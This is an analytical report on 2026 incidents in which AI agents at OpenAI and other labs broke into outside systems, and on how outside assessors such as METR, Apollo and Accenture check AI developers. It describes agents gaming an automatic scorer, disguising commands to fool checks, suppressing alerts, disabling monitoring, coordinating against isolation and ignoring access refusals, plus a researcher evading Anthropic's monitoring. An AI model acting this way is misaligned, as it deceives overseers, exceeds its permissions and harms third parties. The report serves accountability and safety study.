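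METR examined whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether they could get away with it. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and reports of past incidents, including some that companies had shared privately.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. They often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

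To test whether a model would have the opportunity to misbehave, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring with modest effort. But the monitoring would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes and planning. Current models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR thought a model would find it much harder to evade monitoring than the researcher did.

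METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to protect a large one from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become easier within months.

The four companies already knew some of the facts, because they supplied them. Each could see its own incidents and monitoring, but would have struggled to show from its own records that all four faced a similar risk. It is unclear whether the report changed anyone's decisions, and METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

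METR published its overall conclusion but deliberately avoided encouraging readers to compare the four companies on safety or capabilities. The companies could remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor important to the assessment. Customers therefore can't tell from the report which company has the weakest monitoring.

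METR and Redwood looked more closely at OpenAI's AI monitoring system in July and August. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the reviewers have not verified this.

### The second METR exercise

METR's next risk exercise, from August to October 2026, went into more depth but covered only Anthropic. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Faster research leaves less time to notice and prevent new dangers.

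Over about 11 weeks, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and efficiency, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

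METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, partly on the basis of interviews and surveys. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is far above the measured speed-up. They may be overestimating the benefit, or may be much faster at tasks that do little to speed up the research as a whole. METR calls the self-reports challenging to interpret, so they are much better evidence that AI is helping than of how much it helps.

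Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and the acceleration may be smaller for work that is harder to define or check.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed, and more certain that it had not yet done so, than it was.

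KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A factor of two was an important threshold in Anthropic's argument, and the public report made the company's position relative to that threshold look clearer than its own analysis did, though Anthropic was not hiding a completely different result.

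METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, later went further, writing that on her reading Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

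Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That supports the findings, but it also shows that METR told the company little it didn't already know. The assessment mainly benefited outsiders, but they got the conclusions without most of the reasons, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

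McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up in detail would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for removing technical details but a weaker one for the August report's wording, since "about two" helps a competitor no more than "not yet two".

It is not yet known whether the assessment has changed a decision. When METR published it on 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would provide an analysis in the coming weeks, covering where the company stood against its scaling policy and what new safety measures it would take, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

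### What companies do with the findings

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, most of which did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

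For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they identified no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly said it was responding to the finding.

The 86% of findings counted as having no response may include flaws that companies fixed without mentioning the outside report, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security fixes. Companies therefore responded to at least the other 25 findings, or 14%. The true figure could be much higher, but the public has no way to check. Casper also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so he already favoured stronger outside checks, although anyone can apply the study's definition of a response to the same public record.

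The researchers found that only 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced government policy, and that just one of those cases involved binding action.

The Belfer Center's sample gives a much bleaker picture than the cases in which companies worked with outsiders. OpenAI, for example, fixed the flaws CAISI reported and listed the METR recommendations it had adopted. One reason for the difference is that the Belfer Center's sample includes academic work, which researchers can often publish without the company's permission. The published cases from inside companies are mostly those that both parties allowed to appear. In METR's pilot, any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and the public might never have known it had taken part.

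Selective publication can distort the record of what outside testers find. Companies are happy to publicise flaws they have fixed but less keen to publicise those they haven't, and nobody is very interested in tests that found nothing new.

| Result of the assessment | Carried out | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 70 | 21 |
| New flaw, which the company fixes | 20 | 16 |
| New flaw, which the company does not fix | 10 | 2 |

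The published assessments make outside testers look better at finding new flaws, and companies better at fixing them, than they are. Outside testers found a new flaw in 46% of the published assessments (18 of 39), compared with 30% of all assessments. Companies fixed 89% of the flaws in the published record (16 of 18), compared with two-thirds of all the flaws found.

If companies instead mostly blocked the publication of new flaws, the public record would make outside testing look less useful than it is. The published cases are good evidence that outsiders can find things that developers missed, but they can't show how often this happens. Since October, METR's team at Anthropic has been able to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. That should make unwelcome findings at Anthropic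 less likely to go unpublished, but estimating the rate across the industry would require a record of every assessment, including those that found nothing and those that companies kept private.

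## How were the incidents of 2026 detected and disclosed?

In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks to discover that one had broken into an Australian government health portal. In both cases the victim made the first public announcement, although the Australian government knew about its breach only because OpenAI had told it.

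### The known cases

The table lists cases in which a developer's agents got into outside systems without permission. It leaves out AISI's July test because a government institute ran it. A dash marks a missing date or detail.

| Developer and victim | When it happened | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
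| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | – | – | – | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | by 26 August |

The last three cases also happened during tests. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months therefore passed between the first breach and the announcement. Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

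The evidence for the Google case is weaker. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report on the Medicare breach, mentions that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach was in April.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face attack. The publicity may have prompted them to search their records, as the attack had prompted OpenAI to do. They may also have found it easier to admit a problem after a rival had done so.

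The two OpenAI cases have enough dates to show where the time went.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | up to 55 days |
| From the discovery to telling the victim | same day | at least 29 days |
| From telling the victim to the public learning of OpenAI's role | 1 day | 14 days |
| **Total** | **10 days** | **98 days** |

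The first two Medicare stages took 84 days, from the access on 18 June to OpenAI's notice on 10 September. In Australian time, the agent gained access early on 19 June, so both this count and the overall total are a day shorter.

The count for Hugging Face starts when the attack on the company began. OpenAI's agents had already been on the public internet since 8 July, 12 days before OpenAI connected them to the attack, and there had been warning signs since May.

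### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. According to its timeline, staff had several chances to recognise the problem earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that they were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
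- On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents got online again and set up a new message board. Three days later they attacked Hugging Face.

The security tools raised alerts twice before the attack, so OpenAI's main failure was its response. The staff who investigated in June knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

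An alert on 19 July, triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, finally led the company to discover what had happened. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials after its own investigation, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

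OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face three days earlier as a customer worried about its own data, but did not yet know that its models were responsible. By the time it realised, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Hugging Face did much better at detection. It noticed the attack in progress and stopped it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. But it couldn't tell who was behind the attack, and only OpenAI had the records to identify the source.

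OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. When it later ran one of its product monitoring systems on records from the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was not using this system during the test. Blocking the actions would have spoiled the test, but the system could have alerted staff to the attack without interfering.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. Agents that broke into OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, which Axios reports included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

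After the discovery, OpenAI took some time to find everything that was still running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack had stopped, but on 29 July they found another snapshot from the same family still in use and shut it down.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

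Nobody noticed at the time that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal. According to bzh.life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent access, but it kept looking for another way in. Australian investigators will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

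OpenAI came across the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, it might never have done the review. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI then waited about four weeks before telling the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It eventually notified the government in a five-paragraph email to an inbox for security reports from the public.

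During the wait, the government agency Services Australia was unaware of a weakness in its web portal that OpenAI knew about. It took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach. A short warning in August would have let it do so a month earlier.

The Australian government was also slow, and it was largely responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. Its security staff did not see the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived, and they rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

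The Medicare case is therefore mixed evidence for having companies report to governments in private. Private notice lets a victim fix the problem before others can exploit it, but it also gives a second organisation reasons to keep quiet.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research while it was still investigating the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records.

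METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

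Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the software they had to break into could not be exploited in the required way. These agents began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and some recruited others to help. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

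The difference matters because some agents went on to research how to falsify those records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent disguised at least one command as a different one. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an agent that tries to deceive the people or systems checking it is more worrying than one that only steals answers.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which METR explains in detail. The researchers had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could but often had to trust the agents' conclusions.

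These AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the AI reviewer did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that its AI agents were lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

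METR thinks, probably correctly, that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. But relying on that help makes the anecdotes about individual agents less reliable than the basic counts. The researchers tested the completeness of their records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the week of the attack.

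OpenAI also decided what the investigators would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period examined as 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, according to METR, but virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's response.

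The investigation therefore reveals a lot about what the agents did but little about why OpenAI failed to stop them. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June. METR did not see that account before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

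That comparison shows what was missing, but OpenAI did give the investigators substantial access. They spoke to nine of its researchers and received transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. Their account of the agents' behaviour was more detailed and less reassuring than the one OpenAI had given in July.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it.

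The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents get into other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

According to the complaint, OpenAI itself gave the figure of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents during its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number alone doesn't show how many involved an outside system or caused harm.

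Bonta also says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, while evidence mounted that its safeguards could not contain them. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports him, because staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal server and let the test continue. But the timeline alone does not prove Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because on-call staff misjudging an alert is different from executives deciding to accept a known danger.

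The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's account of how the company learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own alert came first and that its staff then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, the attack had been over for days before OpenAI understood what had happened.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. He says it responded to his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, the state's investigators knew of more than 80 incidents but had few of the details needed to judge how serious those incidents were.

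OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the company's new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

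Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted to similar cases. But this does not answer the accusation that OpenAI withheld information. A company could publish a long report on one incident and still refuse to hand over details of many others.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made through the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both named defendants liable, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Another way of counting violations could produce a much larger figure, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

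The state's complaint makes these allegations on "information and belief", and no court has ruled on them. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Did the companies come forward or get found out?

A defender of the companies can point out that they disclosed a lot, much of it embarrassing. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. It invited outsiders in, gave them more records when they asked, and published a report that documents warnings it had missed. Few companies in any industry would do as much without a regulator or court ordering them to.

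Critics reply that the public learned late, and often from someone other than the developer involved. Hugging Face announced the July attack, and the Australian government announced the Medicare breach. The figure of more than 80 incidents became public through a lawsuit. Anthropic waited until after the Hugging Face attack to disclose a breach that dated back to April.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of voluntary disclosure than it looks. The victim had published an account of the attack, contacted the FBI and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its role for long. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the incident quickly and in detail, but the case doesn't show what it would have done if nobody else had known.

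The Medicare case is a better test because only OpenAI knew about the incident. OpenAI searched for past incidents, found this one, which the victim had missed, and reported it. That supports the defenders, although critics can point to the roughly four weeks OpenAI waited before reporting it.

A company's first disclosure can also reassure readers too much if they treat it as final. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had not found any other activity as severe or widespread as the Hugging Face attack, and described "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's accounts. Two weeks later, it had documented the Medicare breach. The July statement may well have been accurate when OpenAI made it, since it explicitly covered only the review so far.

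The critics' account of the timing is more accurate, but the defenders are right that OpenAI was fairly open once it had decided to publish. Much of the delay came before anyone at the company understood what had happened, and a greater willingness to disclose would not have shortened that part. For example, OpenAI discovered one breach in August, so it could not have told Australia about it in June.

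### Why nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden

An incident becomes public only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. Suppose there were *N* incidents in total, the share that anyone detected was *d*, and the share of those that someone disclosed was *s*. The number the public knows about is then:

known incidents = *N* × *d* × *s*

The number of known incidents depends on how many happen, what share of them is detected and what share of those is disclosed. A short list could therefore mean that incidents are rare, that monitoring is poor or that companies don't disclose what they find.

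OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents comes from the company itself, so it doesn't depend on which incidents were made public, but it includes only those OpenAI detected. Eighty known incidents would imply another 20 undetected ones if OpenAI detected 80% of the total, and another 320 if it detected 20%. Bonta suggests that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". He could be right, but the count alone can't show how many incidents went undetected.

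The growing list of incidents does not show that agents misbehaved more in the second half of 2026, because companies searched harder after July and found cases from April, May and June. A company that searches carefully will also look worse than one that doesn't. Eighty incidents among billions of runs would be a very low rate, but that rate is only useful if the search found most of the incidents.

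Scientists sometimes estimate a total they can't count directly by comparing two independent searches. For example, a company might find 80 incidents in its records while victims separately discover ten, with four incidents on both lists. The company would have found four of the ten that victims discovered, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, the total would be 200.

This method does not work well for the incidents of 2026. The searches were not independent, since Hugging Face's discovery led OpenAI to look harder. Large, conspicuous attacks are also more likely to appear on both lists. Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Some victims will never notice an attack, as Services Australia did not, and others may blame an ordinary hacker. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published its first account.

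Companies may also miss incidents that differ from those they already know about. After July, OpenAI improved its ability to find behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack, but this may not help much to detect an agent that works alone and leaves fewer traces. The monitors also have limits. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or use instructions to restrain those models.

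A developer could roughly estimate its detection rate by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors caught. METR did something similar on a small scale when one of its researchers posed as a misbehaving model inside Anthropic. But this method only measures how well a company detects the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to stage.

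## How independent are the outside assessors?

The outside assessors are only partly independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, and governments fund their own institutes. But every assessor needs a developer's permission to look inside the company, and most need its approval to publish what they learn there. These terms improved in autumn 2026, more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

To judge an outside assessment, it helps to ask who pays the assessor, who sets the scope, what the assessor may see, and who controls publication. A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. An unpaid assessor who sees only the finished model will miss what happened during training. Even an assessor who sees everything is of little use to the public if the company can block the report.

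### METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR opened its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note about its own independence, which described the limits of its position more frankly than most assessors have.

METR did well on the first two questions. It accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It also decided for itself what to measure. It concentrated on the model's abilities rather than its alignment because it thinks limits on ability are the main limit on the risk of catastrophe from current models.

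METR's access was narrower. It could send requests to the final model and to a "railfree" version, and read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also gave it a guide to setting up the Codex harness, some test scores, reports of internal incidents, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR could not itself inspect OpenAI's systems.

METR was least independent in what it could publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

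OpenAI's right to block publication covered much of what METR had to say. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had suggested that it could, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion for as long as the scores stayed private. There is no sign that OpenAI used this right or threatened to, but readers still had to trust that it would have allowed an unfavourable report.

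METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It defends the arrangement as a good step forward, and considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets. Both points are fair, since an informal trial is quicker to set up than a formal system, and a company will share more if it knows that its technical details won't be published. But an informal understanding protects an assessor only while the company wants to honour it, which is least certain when the findings are bad.

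### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would admit embedded assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would too. He promised the assessors "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

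Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) outlines the access that embedded assessors should have. They could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and doesn't need Anthropic's prior approval to do so, subject to limited redactions.

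METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most independent of those inside a developer, because METR funds its own work and controls its own conclusions. But Anthropic can still withhold much of the evidence from the public, as it did with METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as assessors, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

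### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro. Depending on the evaluation, this could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. The terms differ widely between the four organisations.

**Apollo** published the fullest account of its terms. It will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the parties' announcements at length. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the commentator known as thezvi.) Apollo will look for "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, by testing four claims:

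1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three. It will see relevant code, training data, and records of models' reasoning and rewards during training, and it can question unfinished versions of the models. But its access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could make the company look bad.

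OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other OpenAI employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how these redactions affect the report.

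**METR** is due to carry out two assessments. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can examine saved versions of the model and records of the run, and it can set its own priorities within the terms agreed with OpenAI. As Mother Jones points out, OpenAI admits in a footnote that this assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. The second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring, but its terms are still preliminary.

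Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps and possible improvements. It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

**Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models to monitor training and fix undesired behaviour. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it's a weak check on OpenAI, because an organisation whose job is to help the research team succeed isn't well placed to tell the public that the team has failed.

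Many safety researchers complained that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of the investigation.

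OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

The reply is accurate, and Anthropic also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, because a company knows what its employees can see without an industry standard. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge, because it linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors and gave them useful things to investigate without being forced to.

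OpenAI's terms have also improved somewhat. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the assessors agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reported that they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is a clear improvement on those terms.

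### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded assessor and announced the partnership on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but no such fund exists yet.

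The fee is only a small part of the financial relationship between the two companies:

- In December 2025, they created a joint business group and announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic (2025)).
- In March 2026, Accenture launched a security product based on Claude, according to El Financiero's *Anthropic no se fía de su propia IA* (2026).
- Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.
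- Accenture forecast earlier in 2026 that its work with important AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in the following year.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded assessors to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, an assessor should not belong to a frontier AI company or be under its control, should not have other significant business with one, and should not accept any reward that depends on its findings.

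Accenture fails the second condition, but there is no sign that it fails either of the others. The second condition matters even when the fee is fixed. In an invented example, a consulting firm makes $5 million a year from assessing a developer and another $50 million from helping clients use that developer's products. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing all this business by 10 percentage points, publishing it has an expected cost of $5.5 million a year. For a firm that only did the assessment, the expected cost would be $0.5 million. The first firm therefore has far more reason to describe a borderline finding gently, even if nobody asks it to.

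Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, are looser than the letter's. They require that an assessor hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet this standard because it serves businesses and governments in many industries and would survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but it could still want to keep Anthropic's business.

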